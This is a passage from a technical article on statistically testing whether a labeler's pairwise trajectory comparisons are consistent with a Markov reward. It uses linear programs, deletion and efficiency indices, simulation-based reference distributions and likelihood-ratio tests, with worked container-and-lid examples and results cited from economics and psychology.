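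Selten's measure suits comparisons because the possible answers are finite and can be counted. Einsiedler (2026) explains in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* that the measure doesn't work for theories that predict exact numbers, because each theory covers a vanishing fraction of the possibilities, however flexible it is.

*Are consumers rational?* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2021) starts from the assumption that the shopper behaves randomly and rejects it only if the purchases are consistent enough. By this standard, a pass on 60 comparisons in 20 dimensions would be evidence against random labeling, since coin tosses would produce it less than 1% of the time. It would still not be evidence against a labeler who cares a little about history.

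### Reward classes that fit anything

The trajectories so far have shared steps, but in many real environments they don't. A simulated robot's state may consist of joint angles and speeds measured to many decimal places, so no two clips will contain exactly the same state. If every trajectory has at least one step that occurs in no other, a reward function can give each trajectory any return by setting the reward for that step. The linear program then rejects only cycles of preferences. If no clip appears in more than one comparison, it rejects nothing, however many comparisons there are.

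Adding detail to the state also makes the test less likely to fail. If the state records the whole history, only a cycle can make it fail. When rewards are linear in a list of features, adding features has the same effect, because the difference vectors will usually be independent once there are more features than comparisons.

Even modest-sized neural networks are flexible enough to cause this problem. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) proves that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can take any chosen values on $n$ points in $d$ dimensions. If a data set has 200 clips of 25 steps, with each step described by 20 numbers, a network with 10,020 weights could assign any reward to each of the 5,000 steps separately. Checking whether *some* network fits the comparisons is therefore uninformative.

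Training doesn't always find such a fit. *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* (2024) reports that the amount of data a network can fit depends on its architecture and the training method, and that networks fit correctly labeled examples more easily than mislabeled ones. Even so, *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) finds that reward models for language models have memorized most of their preference pairs by the end of training. The developers of the language model *Command A* (2025) saw their reward model's performance collapse when they trained it on the same data a second time. A close fit to the training comparisons therefore isn't evidence that the labeler's preferences are Markov.

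No rank calculation is available for a network, but the method of Fudenberg and colleagues still works. A researcher can train the same network on simulated answers and compare its error with that of a naive model, such as one that gives every answer a probability of one half. If the network fits simulated history-dependent answers about as well as the real ones, its good fit to the real ones is uninformative. Counting parameters cannot replace this check, because even a model with few parameters can be too flexible. Fudenberg and colleagues found that a popular theory of choice between gambles fitted most made-up data well with only three parameters.

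The test can fail only if the researcher restricts the reward. One way is to merge similar states, for example by recording only which room the robot is in. A failure then rules out only rewards that treat the merged states alike. Requiring nearby states to have similar rewards doesn't help when the comparisons are noiseless, because dividing any reward by a large enough number satisfies the requirement without changing how the reward ranks trajectories.

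### Why matched comparisons are worth more

The alternative is to choose trajectories that share steps. Matched comparisons do this most efficiently, because their difference vectors are parallel and two answers are enough for a contradiction. If the difference vectors of $k$ comparisons are linearly dependent but those of any smaller subset are not, only 2 of the $2^k$ possible sets of strict answers are inconsistent. That is half of the sets for a matched pair, a quarter for three comparisons and about one in a million for the 21 comparisons in 20 dimensions.

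In continuous environments, matched pairs almost never arise by chance, so a researcher has to build them. For example, different openings can all end with the robot in its charging dock, followed by the same two continuations. For labelers like the lunch labeler, the design should also include the reverse, with the same choice of opening before different endings.

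## Labeler noise and distance from consistency

Matched comparisons make the exact test more sensitive to history, but also more sensitive to mistakes. Suppose a labeler has a true Markov reward and answers each question wrongly 10% of the time, independently. The chance that 100 answers are all correct is $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.003%. The chance of passing is somewhat higher, because some wrong answers fit another Markov reward. If this labeler answers all six container pairs once, the answers are all correct 53% of the time and pass the linear program 60% of the time, so the test wrongly concludes that no Markov reward exists 40% of the time.

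### Which mistakes cause a rejection

A labeling mistake can cause a rejection only if the comparison's difference vector is a weighted sum of the others. Otherwise, no certificate can include the comparison, whichever way the labeler answers. For example, suppose a robot's garage trips share no steps with its kitchen trips, and the data contain a single comparison of two garage trips. A wrong answer to that comparison changes the fitted reward for the garage but can't cause a rejection.

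A single mistake in a long relation also rarely produces a contradiction. If a contradiction needs 21 comparisons, only about one in a million possible sets of answers produces it. But in a matched pair, one mistake always produces a contradiction.

Most mistakes occur on near-ties. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a labeler picks the worse trajectory 5% of the time if the returns differ by 3, but 48% of the time if they differ by 0.1. A single mistake on a near-tie often leaves the comparisons consistent, since a slightly different reward would reverse that preference. Inconsistency usually arises when a labeler judges the same small difference many times and gives conflicting answers. Suppose the red lid's reward exceeds the blue lid's by 0.1, and a labeler chooses between them on ten containers. All ten answers agree only 0.2% of the time, so the linear program almost always finds no reward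 function that fits them. With a difference of 3, they agree 62% of the time.

Reported ties are even more sensitive to noise, because the program requires the two returns to be exactly equal. Suppes describes a remedy called a *semiorder*, in which a person reports a preference only if the difference exceeds some threshold. A tie then means only that the returns differ by no more than the threshold, so the program can replace the equation with two inequalities. But Suppes knew of no experiment that had used semiorders systematically, and doubted that purely algebraic treatments of error were practical for real data.

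### Measuring the distance

An analyst can compute how far the answers are from fitting a Markov reward, not just whether they fit. For example, a labeler who likes the container and lid to differ in color, and otherwise prefers red, ranks the trajectories RB, BR, RR, BB from best to worst. This labeler gives seven answers to three questions and rates the strength of each preference from 0 to 1. Let $x$ be the red container's reward minus the blue one's, and $y$ the same difference for the lids, after discounting.

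| Answer | Times given | Condition | Stated strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| BR over RR | 3 | $-x \ge 1$ | 0.2 |
| RR over BB | 2 | $x + y \ge 1$ | 0.6 |
| RB over BR | 2 | $x - y \ge 1$ | 0.5 |

Adding the last two conditions gives $x \ge 1$, which contradicts the first. The seven answers contain no cycle, since they all agree with the labeler's own ranking. Three measures of distance give the following results.

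| Measure | Input | Output | Result here | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total slack | Difference vectors | Total shortfall | 6 | One linear program |
| Deletions | Difference vectors | Fewest answers to remove | 2 | An integer program |
| Efficiency index | Difference vectors and strengths | A number from 0 to 1 | 0.8 | A few linear programs |

The *slack* of an answer is the amount by which a reward misses the required lead. The program lets each answer have some slack and minimizes the total:

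$$\min_{R,\,s}\ \sum_i s_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad d_i \cdot R \ge 1 - s_i, \qquad s_i \ge 0.$$

For a tie, $d_j \cdot R$ must lie between $-s_j$ and $s_j$. The total is zero exactly when some Markov reward fits. It can't exceed the number of strict preferences, because a reward of zero everywhere misses each one by 1.

In the example, the best solution is $x = 1$, $y = 0$. It satisfies the last two conditions and misses the first by 2, which counts three times, for a total of 6. The solver's dual values prove that no reward does better. They form a certificate with the largest possible total weight, given that no answer may weigh more than 1. Here the weights are 1 on each of the three answers for BR over RR and ¾ on each of the other four, which also add up to 6.

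Slack is quick to compute, but it depends on the size of the difference vectors. A comparison of trajectories that differ in fifty steps can outweigh many comparisons of trajectories that differ in one. The reward with the least slack also does not always contradict the fewest answers. In the example it contradicts three, whereas the reward $x = -1$, $y = 2$ contradicts only the two that prefer RB to BR. This second reward misses each of those by 4, so its total slack is 8.

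Counting deletions avoids the problem of size. In economics, the Houtman-Maks index, named after a 1985 paper by Houtman and Maks, is the largest share of choices that are consistent with one another. Here it is 5/7, because removing either the two answers that prefer RR to BB or the two that prefer RB to BR makes the rest consistent. Reversing either pair instead of removing it also works. In general, the minimum numbers of deletions and reversals are equal when all preferences are strict and no difference vector is zero, because a small change to the reward then breaks any tie among the deleted comparisons.

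To find the smallest number of deletions, an integer program gives each answer a switch $z_i$ that is either 0 or 1:

$$\min_{R,\,z}\ \sum_i z_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad d_i \cdot R \ge 1 - M z_i.$$

Setting $z_i = 1$ turns off the condition if $M$ is large enough. If $M$ is too small, the program may report too many deletions. Many solvers can switch conditions on and off directly, without an $M$.

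Computing the distance from consistency is NP-hard in general. If every trajectory has a step that no other trajectory has, comparisons are inconsistent only when they form a cycle. The task is then to remove the fewest arrows from a network of trajectories, where each arrow is a comparison, so that no cycle remains. Richard Karp proved in 1972 that this is NP-hard. With few unknown rewards, a simpler method is to check every region between the planes that the comparisons define. The example has three lines and six regions, so this takes a minute by hand, but with 100 comparisons and 20 unknowns there can be more than $10^{20}$ regions.

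The third measure adapts an index that the economist Sydney Afriat devised to measure how consistent shoppers' choices are. The index shrinks all budgets by the same fraction until the contradictions disappear, which discards the revealed preferences over baskets that were only slightly cheaper. An index of 0.95 means that ignoring savings of up to 5% removes the contradictions.

Trajectories have no prices, so a version for comparisons needs another measure of strength, such as the labeler's own rating or the share of repeated answers that agree. The algorithm discards all answers up to some strength and runs the linear program on the rest. Discarding more answers never creates a contradiction, so the analyst can use binary search to find the lowest threshold that leaves a consistent set. This takes about seven linear programs for 100 different strengths. In the example, discarding answers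 with a strength of 0.2 or less removes the three that prefer BR to RR, and the remaining four are consistent. The index is therefore $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$.

This index depends only on the worst contradiction, so one contradiction among strongly felt preferences makes it low, even if a thousand other answers fit perfectly. The three measures also reject different answers, and none of them can show which answers were mistakes. The slack and efficiency measures reject the preference for BR over RR, while the deletion count keeps it.

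### What distance would noise alone produce?

The size of a distance such as two deletions out of seven can only be judged against a *reference distribution*, which gives the distances that a labeler with a Markov reward would produce by making mistakes. This distribution depends on the error rate and the list of pairs. For example, if every possible set of answers to those pairs is consistent with a Markov reward, the distance is always zero, however careless the labeler is.

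A simulation supplies the reference distribution:

1. Find the Markov reward that contradicts the fewest answers.
2. Work out its answers to the same list of questions, with the same repeats, and flip each one with a probability equal to the estimated error rate.
3. Compute the distance of the simulated answers from consistency, refitting the reward from scratch.
4. Repeat this a thousand times or more, and record how often the simulated distance is at least as large as the real one.

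Refitting matters because the real distance is also calculated using a reward fitted to the data. The seven-answer example is small enough that its probabilities can be calculated exactly.

| Error rate | Chance that a Markov labeler needs two or more deletions |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 4% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 20% | 34% |
| 29% | 50% |

The seven answers are strong evidence against a Markov reward if the labeler makes mistakes 2% of the time, but they are unremarkable if the rate is 10%. The two rewards that tie for the best fit give the same probability of needing two or more deletions, but other Markov rewards can give a slightly higher one. For example, at a 10% error rate, the answers of a labeler who cares much more about having a blue container than about the lid need two or more deletions 13% of the time. A cautious analyst would simulate several rewards and report the highest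 probability.

The conclusion thus depends heavily on the error rate, and counting the answers that the best-fitting Markov reward contradicts is not a reliable way to estimate it. That reward contradicts two of the seven answers, which suggests a rate of 2/7, or 29%. At that rate, the observed distance is exactly what one would expect from a Markov labeler. But this estimate treats every contradiction as a mistake, including those that arise because the labeler's preferences depend on history. The stronger that dependence, the higher the estimated error rate, and the less likely the test is to detect the dependence. The estimate can also be too low. When the labeler does have a Markov reward, the best-fitting reward agrees with some of the mistaken answers, so the number of contradictions understates the error rate.

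Repeating questions gives an estimate of the labeler's error rate that doesn't depend on the form of the reward. If a labeler makes independent mistakes at a rate $\varepsilon$, two answers to the same question disagree with probability $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, so disagreement on 18% of repeats implies an error rate of 10%. In the example, all the repeated answers agreed. With an error rate of 29%, this would happen only 14% of the time, which is some reason to doubt the 29% estimate.

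The repeats should cover the same pairs as the test, because a labeler who is reliable on clear-cut pairs may be guessing on near-ties. They should also be far enough apart that the labeler doesn't remember the first answer; otherwise the error rate would look too low. Even well-designed repeats miss systematic mistakes, because someone who always overlooks the same dropped towel will give the same wrong answer each time.

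Conflicting answers to a repeated comparison raise the deletion count for every kind of reward. If a labeler prefers RR to RB seven times and RB to RR three times, at least three answers must be deleted, whether or not the reward may depend on history. It therefore helps to compute the deletion count again with an unrestricted trajectory utility, for which only cycles force deletions. The difference between the two counts is due to the Markov assumption, and the same simulation can supply a reference distribution for it. In the seven-answer example, the first count is two and the second is zero, so both deletions are due to the Markov assumption.

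### Exact tests of discounting on real choices

In *Testable Implications of Models of Intertemporal Choice*, the economists Echenique, Imai and Saito used linear programs to run exact tests on people's noisy choices about money over time. They tested the standard model, a discounted sum with a separate term for each date, on data from two earlier experiments. In the first experiment, 97 people each made 45 choices, dividing 100 tokens between an earlier and a later payment at various exchange rates. In the second, 1,060 members of an American internet panel each made 12 choices about dividing $500.

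| Model | 97 people, 45 choices | 1,060 people, 12 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential discounting | 30% pass | 21% pass |
| Any sum of separate terms, one for each date | 52% pass | 43% pass |

The model in the second row lets the value of money vary from date to date in any way (as long as each extra dollar is worth no more than the last), so a failure there isn't due to the wrong discount factor. It can't be due to cycles either, since the budgets never crossed. All 601 people who failed this model in the larger experiment, and 36 of the 47 in the smaller one, had a contradiction involving only two choices and two dates.

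The exact test can't distinguish people who don't evaluate each date separately from people who do but make small errors, so these results are weaker evidence against separate evaluation than they seem. Echenique, Imai and Saito simulated the choices of an exponential discounter in the smaller experiment, with budgets of around $20, and added random noise to the amounts. About half of the simulated people passed when the noise had a standard deviation of five cents, and none passed when it was fifty cents.

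Most of the 30% of real participants who passed followed a simple rule. In the smaller experiment, 83% of those who passed took nothing on the earlier date whenever waiting paid more, and people who do this always pass. Choosing all or nothing also gives people little opportunity to make small errors.

The same simulations compared the noise with the typical gap between a real person's choices and those of a single discounter fitted to everyone, which was about six dollars. That is far larger than fifty cents and might reflect more than noise, but it includes differences in taste between people as well as any failure of the model, so it has the same weakness as an error rate estimated from misfit. The economists say they have no clear benchmark for a normal amount of noise. Asking some of the 45 questions twice would have provided one.

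### Cancellation tests in psychology

Psychologists face the same problem in *conjoint measurement*, the study of whether two attributes make separate, additive contributions to a judgment, as a container and a lid would under a Markov reward. With three containers $a, b, c$ and three lids $w, x, y$, additivity implies a rule called *double cancellation*:

$$ax \succsim bw \ \text{ and } \ by \succsim cx \quad\text{imply}\quad ay \succsim cw.$$

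Adding the two premises cancels $b$ and $x$, which leaves the conclusion. Triple cancellation is the corresponding rule with three premises.

From the 1980s onwards, researchers developed *order-restricted* tests, which apply the inequalities to the probabilities behind the answers instead of the answers themselves, so a few contrary answers don't refute the rule. *The exchangeable multinomial model as an approach to testing deterministic axioms* (Karabatsos, 2005) takes a related approach that keeps the rule in its exact form. It estimates how often people's response patterns obey the rule and tests whether that probability could be as high as some chosen level. The test uses a Bayes factor, the ratio by which the data change the odds of a hypothesis, and rejects the level if this factor is below 1/10.

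One application uses data on 109 people recalling words over several trials, with the trial and the word as the two attributes. The text describes a real experiment, but the table captions call the data simulated. Of the 109 response patterns, 88 were compatible with double cancellation and 94 with triple cancellation. The method did not reject a compliance rate of at least 75% for double cancellation or at least 90% for triple cancellation, but it rejected stricter levels. When Karabatsos treated each person separately instead of pooling them, the strictest level not rejected for triple cancellation fell to 75%.

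These compliance rates are close to what random response patterns would produce. Six of the eight possible patterns obey double cancellation, so patterns drawn at random would comply 75% of the time, compared with 81% in the data. For triple cancellation, 14 of the 16 possible patterns comply, so the random rate is 88%, compared with 86% in the data. A high compliance rate, like a raw distance, therefore needs to be compared with a reference distribution.

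Later work puts more weight on simulation and on testing the axioms together. Domingue (2014), in *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales*, evaluates an improved order-restricted method on simulated data before applying it to a reading assessment. *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* simulates samples of 250 and 1,000 test-takers, varies how closely they follow an additive model, and measures how far double cancellation holds. Karabatsos (2017), in *On Bayesian Testing of Additive Conjoint Measurement Axioms Using Synthetic Likelihood*, tests all the cancellation conditions at once instead of separately and allows for uncertainty about the observed orderings.

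Order-restricted tests also require an assumption about where the noise comes from. *Multinomial Models with Linear Inequality Constraints* (Heck and Davis-Stober, 2018) distinguishes two possibilities. In the first, a person has one fixed set of preferences but makes mistakes at a limited rate, such as below 20% on each question. In the second, preferences vary between occasions or people, but every answer matches the preferences held at that moment, so the choice probabilities are a weighted average of the patterns that the theory allows.

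In the seven-answer example, any Markov reward without ties agrees with one or two of the labeler's three preferences. If the preferences vary but are always Markov, the probabilities of the three answers must add up to between 1 and 2. The observed shares add up to 3, because the labeler answered each comparison the same way every time. But with only seven answers, the most favorable mixture of Markov rewards would still produce this result 7% of the time, whereas a labeler with one fixed Markov reward and a 2% error rate would give answers that need two or more deletions only 0.6% of the time.

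With more data, an order-restricted test can compare how well the probabilities fit when they must obey the inequalities and when they are unrestricted. The textbook reference distribution is wrong for inequality restrictions, which Davis-Stober addressed in 2009. There can also be very many inequalities. Heck and Davis-Stober analyze a model of varying preferences that has 75,834 nonredundant inequalities.

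## Statistical tests that model the noise

The simulations in the last section assumed that the labeler had the same error rate on every question. A choice model such as Bradley-Terry makes errors more likely when two trajectories are nearly tied. With such a model, an analyst can check whether a Markov reward predicts the answers noticeably worse than a less restricted model does. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the usual method already fits rewards by maximizing the likelihood of a choice model, so this check requires little extra work.

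### Three nested models

Write $p_{ij}$ for the probability that the labeler picks trajectory $i$ over trajectory $j$, and $F$ for the link function.

- The *full model* gives every pair its own probability $p_{ij}$, with no connection between pairs.
- The *utility model* sets $p_{ij} = F(U_i - U_j)$, where each trajectory has a freely chosen utility $U_i$.
- The *Markov model* also requires $U_i = c(\tau_i)\cdot R$, so that every utility is a count vector times a reward.

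Each model is a special case of the one above it. To compare two of them, fit both to the same answers and compute the *likelihood-ratio statistic*

$$\Lambda = 2\,(\log L_{\text{larger}} - \log L_{\text{smaller}}),$$

where $L$ is the highest probability that a model can give to the observed answers. This is twice the gap between the two minimized cross-entropy losses, if the losses are sums over answers and not averages. When the smaller model is correct and there are enough labels, $\Lambda$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. The shape of that distribution depends only on its *degrees of freedom*, the number of free parameters that the larger model adds. The usual 5% cutoff is 3.84 for one degree of freedom and 7.81 for three.

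Comparing the utility model with the full model tests whether one number per trajectory could produce all the probabilities. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) notes that under Bradley-Terry, two of the probabilities among three items determine the third. If a labeler picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, the odds multiply, so the labeler must pick A over C 84% of the time. A cycle violates this, but so does picking A over C only 60% of the time, even though the majority preferences then contain no cycle. A large test statistic can therefore mean cyclic preferences or just the wrong link function. It isn't evidence for a history-dependent reward, because such a reward also gives each trajectory a single utility.

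Comparing the Markov model with the utility model tests whether the utilities are sums of rewards for individual steps. This comparison is the relevant one for history dependence. Testing the Markov model directly against the full model mixes this question with whether the utility model fits.

### Six degrees of freedom

With all six container pairs, the full model has six free probabilities. The utility model has three free numbers, because adding a constant to all four utilities doesn't change the probabilities. The Markov model has two, one for the containers and one for the lids. Of the six degrees of freedom, two are for the Markov reward, one is for the step from the Markov model to the utility model, and three are for cycles.

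The single degree of freedom in the middle belongs to the *interaction* between container and lid,

$$U(RR) + U(BB) - U(RB) - U(BR).$$

It is zero under every Markov reward because the steps cancel, as they did in the matching labeler's certificate. A positive value means that having matching colors is worth something in addition to what each color is worth on its own.

Suppose a labeler answers each of the six questions 20 times.

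| Question | Answers for the first trajectory |
|---|---|
| RR or RB | 16 of 20 |
| RR or BR | 16 of 20 |
| BB or RB | 12 of 20 |
| BB or BR | 12 of 20 |
| RR or BB | 11 of 20 |
| RB or BR | 10 of 20 |

Fitting the models with the logistic link, and starting from a model in which every answer is a coin toss, gives the following statistics.

| Models compared | What the step adds | Degrees of freedom | $\Lambda$ | Chance of a value this large |
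|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss and Markov | Rewards for colors | 2 | 2.5 | 28% |
| Markov and utility | Interaction | 1 | 13.4 | 0.03% |
| Utility and full | Cycles | 3 | 1.3 | 72% |
| Coin toss and full | Everything | 6 | 17.2 | 0.8% |

The utility model fits well, with utilities of 1.14 for RR, 0.59 for BB and zero for the other two, so the interaction is 1.73. The Markov model fits much worse. Since the labeler's preferences show no sign of cycles, a history-dependent reward is a reasonable explanation.

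Testing the Markov model directly against the full model gives a statistic of 14.7 on four degrees of freedom. If the Markov model were true, noise alone would produce a value at least this large 0.5% of the time. The evidence looks weaker because the three degrees of freedom for cycles add noise and, here, almost no signal. This effect grows with the number of trajectories. If a labeler compares every pair among 30 trajectories, cycles account for 406 degrees of freedom.

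A test aimed at particular departures can detect them more often than a general test, but it can miss others. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) shows this in simulations with 30 items and 10 comparisons per pair, where each comparison records the strength of the preference as a number. When the data contained three cycles, a test for exactly those three found them 71% of the time, against 37% for a general test. With stronger cycles, a test for the wrong ones succeeded only 35% of the time, while the general test almost never missed. Similarly, a researcher who tests trajectory comparisons only for matching colors could miss a labeler who cares about some other aspect of history.

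The interaction test has long been used outside reinforcement learning. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) describes an experiment in which consumers compared eight coffees that differed in brew strength, roast color and brand, with two levels of each. There were 28 pairs and 26 judgments per pair. A model in which the three factors contribute separately corresponds to a Markov reward on three steps. Allowing pairs of factors to interact improved the fit by 15.34 on three degrees of freedom. If the factors did not interact, an improvement at least that large would occur about 0.2% of the time. The effect of at least one factor therefore depended on another, much as the value of a lid can depend on the container.

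Bradley also illustrates the test for cycles with a taste test of four versions of a product. People compared five of the six pairs, which leaves two degrees of freedom, and the statistic was 2.02. In Bradley's experience with food and consumer testing, the utility model usually fits. When it doesn't, one item often has a characteristic that the others lack, and people judge that item by a different standard.

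If the labeler has a Markov reward but makes errors that don't follow the logistic link function, the utility model may fit badly, and the test for cycles can reject it. The interaction test is safer in the six-pair design. Under any shared link, a Markov labeler picks the red lid equally often on either container, so the resulting errors in the logistic fit cancel out of the estimated interaction if all six pairs have the same number of labels. The errors no longer cancel if one container has 100 labels and the other has 10.

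### Why one label per pair is not enough

The test for cycles needs repeated labels for the same pair. If each pair has only one label, the full model can fit every label by setting each probability to 0 or 1, and its likelihood is then exactly one, as the textbook chapter *Deviance and model fit* explains. The statistic reduces to $-2\log L$ for the smaller model, which mostly reflects how close the labeler's decisions were.

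If a labeler tosses a coin on each of 100 different pairs, a reward of zero everywhere describes the labeler exactly. Each answer adds $2\ln 2$ to the statistic, whichever way it goes, so the total is always 138.6. A chi-squared variable with 100 degrees of freedom exceeds that only 0.6% of the time, so an analyst who trusts the chi-squared table would always reject the correct model. If the labeler's returns instead differ by 3 in every pair, the correct model gives an average total of about 38, far below 100, so even a model that fits considerably worse would pass.

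Repeated labels let the full model estimate real probabilities. According to University of Chicago lecture notes, analysts should rely on the chi-squared approximation only when most groups contain at least five answers of each kind. The container data nearly meet this standard, with four answers in the smallest groups. With fewer labels, an analyst can simulate the reference distribution as in the last section, refitting both models to each simulated data set.

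Repeating comparisons does not help this test unless some of the compared pairs form a closed loop, such as A with B, B with C and C with A. Singh and Davidov prove that without such a loop their statistic is always zero, because suitable utilities can reproduce any set of answers.

The interaction test doesn't need repeated labels on the same pair. *Saturated model in binomial glm*, a post on a mailing list for users of the statistics software R, warns against testing a model's fit on ungrouped yes-or-no data, but adds that the difference in fit between two fixed models doesn't depend on how the answers are grouped. The Markov and utility models are both fixed in this sense, so single labels on many different pairs are enough to compare them.

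The trajectories must recur across pairs, though. If each one appears in only one pair, the utility model can also fit every answer perfectly, and the same problem returns. There should also be far fewer utilities than answers. *Likelihood ratio tests in random graph models with increasing dimensions* (2023) proves that the chi-squared distribution can still apply as the number of items grows, when the hypothesis concerns only a fixed few of them. But a Markov reward restricts all the utilities at once, so simulation is safer for large collections of trajectories.

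### Data that pass the linear program

Suppose the linear program finds a reward $R$ with $d_i \cdot R \ge 1$ for every answer. Multiplying $R$ by a large number $t$ raises the probability of each answer to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-t\,d_i\cdot R}},$$

which approaches 1 as $t$ grows. The likelihood keeps rising and never reaches its limit, so the Markov model has no finite best fit. Statisticians call such data *completely separated*. For strict preferences, complete separation and a pass on the linear program are the same thing.

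Even when the linear program fails, there may be no finite best fit. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) restates Albert and Anderson's 1984 theorem that a finite best fit exists only if the data *overlap*, meaning that every reward gets at least one answer right and at least one wrong. (This excludes rewards that tie every compared pair, which don't affect the likelihood.) A third case lies between separation and overlap. Suppose a labeler prefers RR to RB, BB to BR, and RR to BR. The first two answers contradict each other about the lids, so the linear program fails. But only the third answer involves the containers, so the likelihood keeps rising as the red container's reward grows.

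A small change to the linear program detects both kinds of infinite fit. Candès and Sur use a version that maximizes the sum of the leads $d_i \cdot R$, requires each lead to be at least zero, and keeps every reward between −1 and 1. If the maximum is positive, the likelihood has no finite peak.

Likelihood-ratio tests still work in these cases, because the likelihood has a limiting value even when the rewards don't. Bradley uses this limit to handle a taste test in which two products always beat the other two. If the answers pass the linear program, the Markov model's likelihood has a limit of one, the highest possible value, so $\Lambda$ is zero and the test cannot reject. The likelihood-ratio test therefore passes all data that the linear program passes, as well as some that the program rejects.

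Infinite estimates are common when answers are predictable. For coin-toss answers and normally distributed data, Candès and Sur recover Cover's threshold of two comparisons per unknown, above which the data almost always overlap. This threshold rises without limit as answers become more predictable. *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation in generalized linear models with large data sets* (2023) reports infinite estimates even with about 5.5 million observations, in a similar model with 37 variables. If someone trains a reward on separated data by gradient descent, without a penalty on large rewards, the rewards keep growing without an error message, and their final size depends on when training stops.

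### The simplest test

Matched comparisons allow a test with no fitted reward at all. Let $p_R$ be the probability that the labeler picks the red lid when the container is red, and $p_B$ the same probability when the container is blue. Under a Markov reward and a link function that both questions share,

$$p_R = F\big(\gamma(L_r - L_b)\big) = p_B.$$

The analyst only needs to test whether two proportions are equal, which doesn't require knowing $F$, $\gamma$ or the rewards. In the data above, the labeler picked the red lid 16 times out of 20 on the red container and 8 times out of 20 on the blue one. The likelihood-ratio statistic for equal proportions is 6.9 on one degree of freedom. If the proportions were equal, a statistic at least this large would occur about 0.9% of the time. The interaction test gave stronger evidence because it also uses the choice between containers, where the answers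 happened to split the same way.

Rejecting equality means rejecting the combination of a Markov reward and a shared link, so it doesn't show that the reward itself is non-Markov. For example, a labeler with a Markov reward may find lids harder to see on a blue container and choose more carelessly there, picking the red lid 65% of the time compared with 80% on the other container. Openings of different lengths cause the same problem if the labeler discounts later rewards.

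A test can avoid assuming a shared link by giving each pair its own function $F_{ij}$, which only has to increase with the difference in return and equal one half when the returns are equal. A Markov reward then implies only that $p_R$ and $p_B$ are on the same side of one half, or that both equal one half. A simple test rejects if the two majorities are in opposite directions and each is significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. With 20 answers to each question, this requires a split of at least 15 to 5 on both containers. The labeler's 16 to 4 is enough, but 12 to 8 in the other direction is not, since 20 flips of a fair coin would give 12 or more heads 25% of the time. This test therefore does not reject a Markov reward, although the same answers do reject one if the link is assumed to be shared.

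The two versions compare as follows when there are plenty of labels.

| Labeler | Equal probabilities | Same side of one half |
|---|---|---|
| Matching labeler, choosing lids | Rejected | Rejected |
| Lunch labeler, choosing lids | Rejected (98% and 88% for red) | Passes |
| Lunch labeler, choosing containers | Rejected (73% and 27% for red) | Rejected |
| Markov labeler, more careless on blue containers | Wrongly rejected | Passes |

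The lunch labeler's preference for the red lid is weaker on a blue container, which counts as evidence against a Markov reward only in the version of the test with a shared link. The labeler's choice of container reverses with the lid, so both versions reject a Markov reward on that comparison.

The version without a shared link is safer for one person's answers, but pooling answers from several people reverses this. If each person has a Markov reward and a single link of their own, and the same people answer both questions, the group's two probabilities are still equal. Without a shared link, the group's probabilities can fall on opposite sides of one half even when each person's do not. Suppose one person picks the red lid 95% of the time on a red container and 55% on a blue one, while another picks it 40% and 10% of the time. Each person stays on one side of one half, but the averages,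 about 68% and 33%, are on opposite sides. An analyst should therefore run the version without a shared link on one person at a time.

The link-free idea extends to a whole data set by letting each pair have its own link function. The Markov model then requires only that the labeler's true majority preferences pass the linear-program test, while the utility model requires only that they contain no cycle, a property psychologists call *weak stochastic transitivity*.

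Failing to reject consistency does not establish that a labeler is consistent. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) therefore uses a violation of transitivity as the null hypothesis. The statistic measures how much the likelihood of the data drops under the closest set of probabilities that violates transitivity. When probabilities lie on the boundary at one half, the test needs a different reference distribution, a mixture of chi-squared distributions called *chi-bar-squared*. Toyoda proves that a cutoff of 4.23 gives a 5% error rate in large samples, regardless of the number of items. The proof assumes that people compare every pair equally often, and the simulations use between 100 and 900 comparisons per pair.

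The same reversal works for matched comparisons. To show that a labeler prefers the same lid on both containers, an analyst can require two individually significant majorities in the same direction. This result would support memorylessness for this choice, but not a Markov reward, because the lunch labeler would meet the same requirement.

### The test of Makur and Singh

*Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) provides a test of the utility model with proven error bounds. A *generalized Thurstone model* is a utility model with a known link function, such as the logistic curve of Bradley-Terry or the cumulative bell curve of Louis Thurstone's 1927 model. The test has four steps.

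1. Split the labels for each pair into two halves.
2. Estimate the utilities $\hat U$ from one half by maximum likelihood.
3. Use the other half to measure how far the labeler's probabilities are from the predictions $\hat F_{ij} = F(\hat U_i - \hat U_j)$.
4. Reject the model if this distance exceeds a threshold found by simulation.

If item $i$ wins $Z_{ij}$ of the $k_{ij}$ comparisons in the second half, the distance is

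$$T = \sum_{i,j} \left( \frac{Z_{ij}(Z_{ij}-1)}{k_{ij}(k_{ij}-1)} - 2\hat F_{ij}\,\frac{Z_{ij}}{k_{ij}} + \hat F_{ij}^2 \right).$$

Each term estimates $(p_{ij} - \hat F_{ij})^2$. Squaring the gap between the observed share and the prediction gives too large an estimate on average, because the labels are noisy. Makur and Singh correct this by replacing the squared share with the fraction of label pairs in which both labels favor $i$, whose average is exactly $p_{ij}^2$. Suppose the prediction is 0.6 and item $i$ wins 8 of 10 comparisons. The squared gap is 0.04, while the corrected term is $\frac{56}{90} - 0.96 + 0.36 \approx 0.022$. The correction requires at least two labels in the second half, so a pair of items with fewer than three labels in total contributes nothing.

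To set the threshold, Makur and Singh draw random utilities, simulate the same number of labels per pair, and compute $T$. They repeat this 400 times and take the 95th percentile. The threshold hardly changed when they drew the utilities in two clusters instead of spreading them evenly, which suggests that it doesn't depend much on the true utilities.

Splitting the data makes the proofs possible but wastes labels. In a simulation with the logistic link, a version of the test without splitting made fewer errors overall. The split version performed about as well as an earlier test that covers only the Bradley-Terry model, from *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024).

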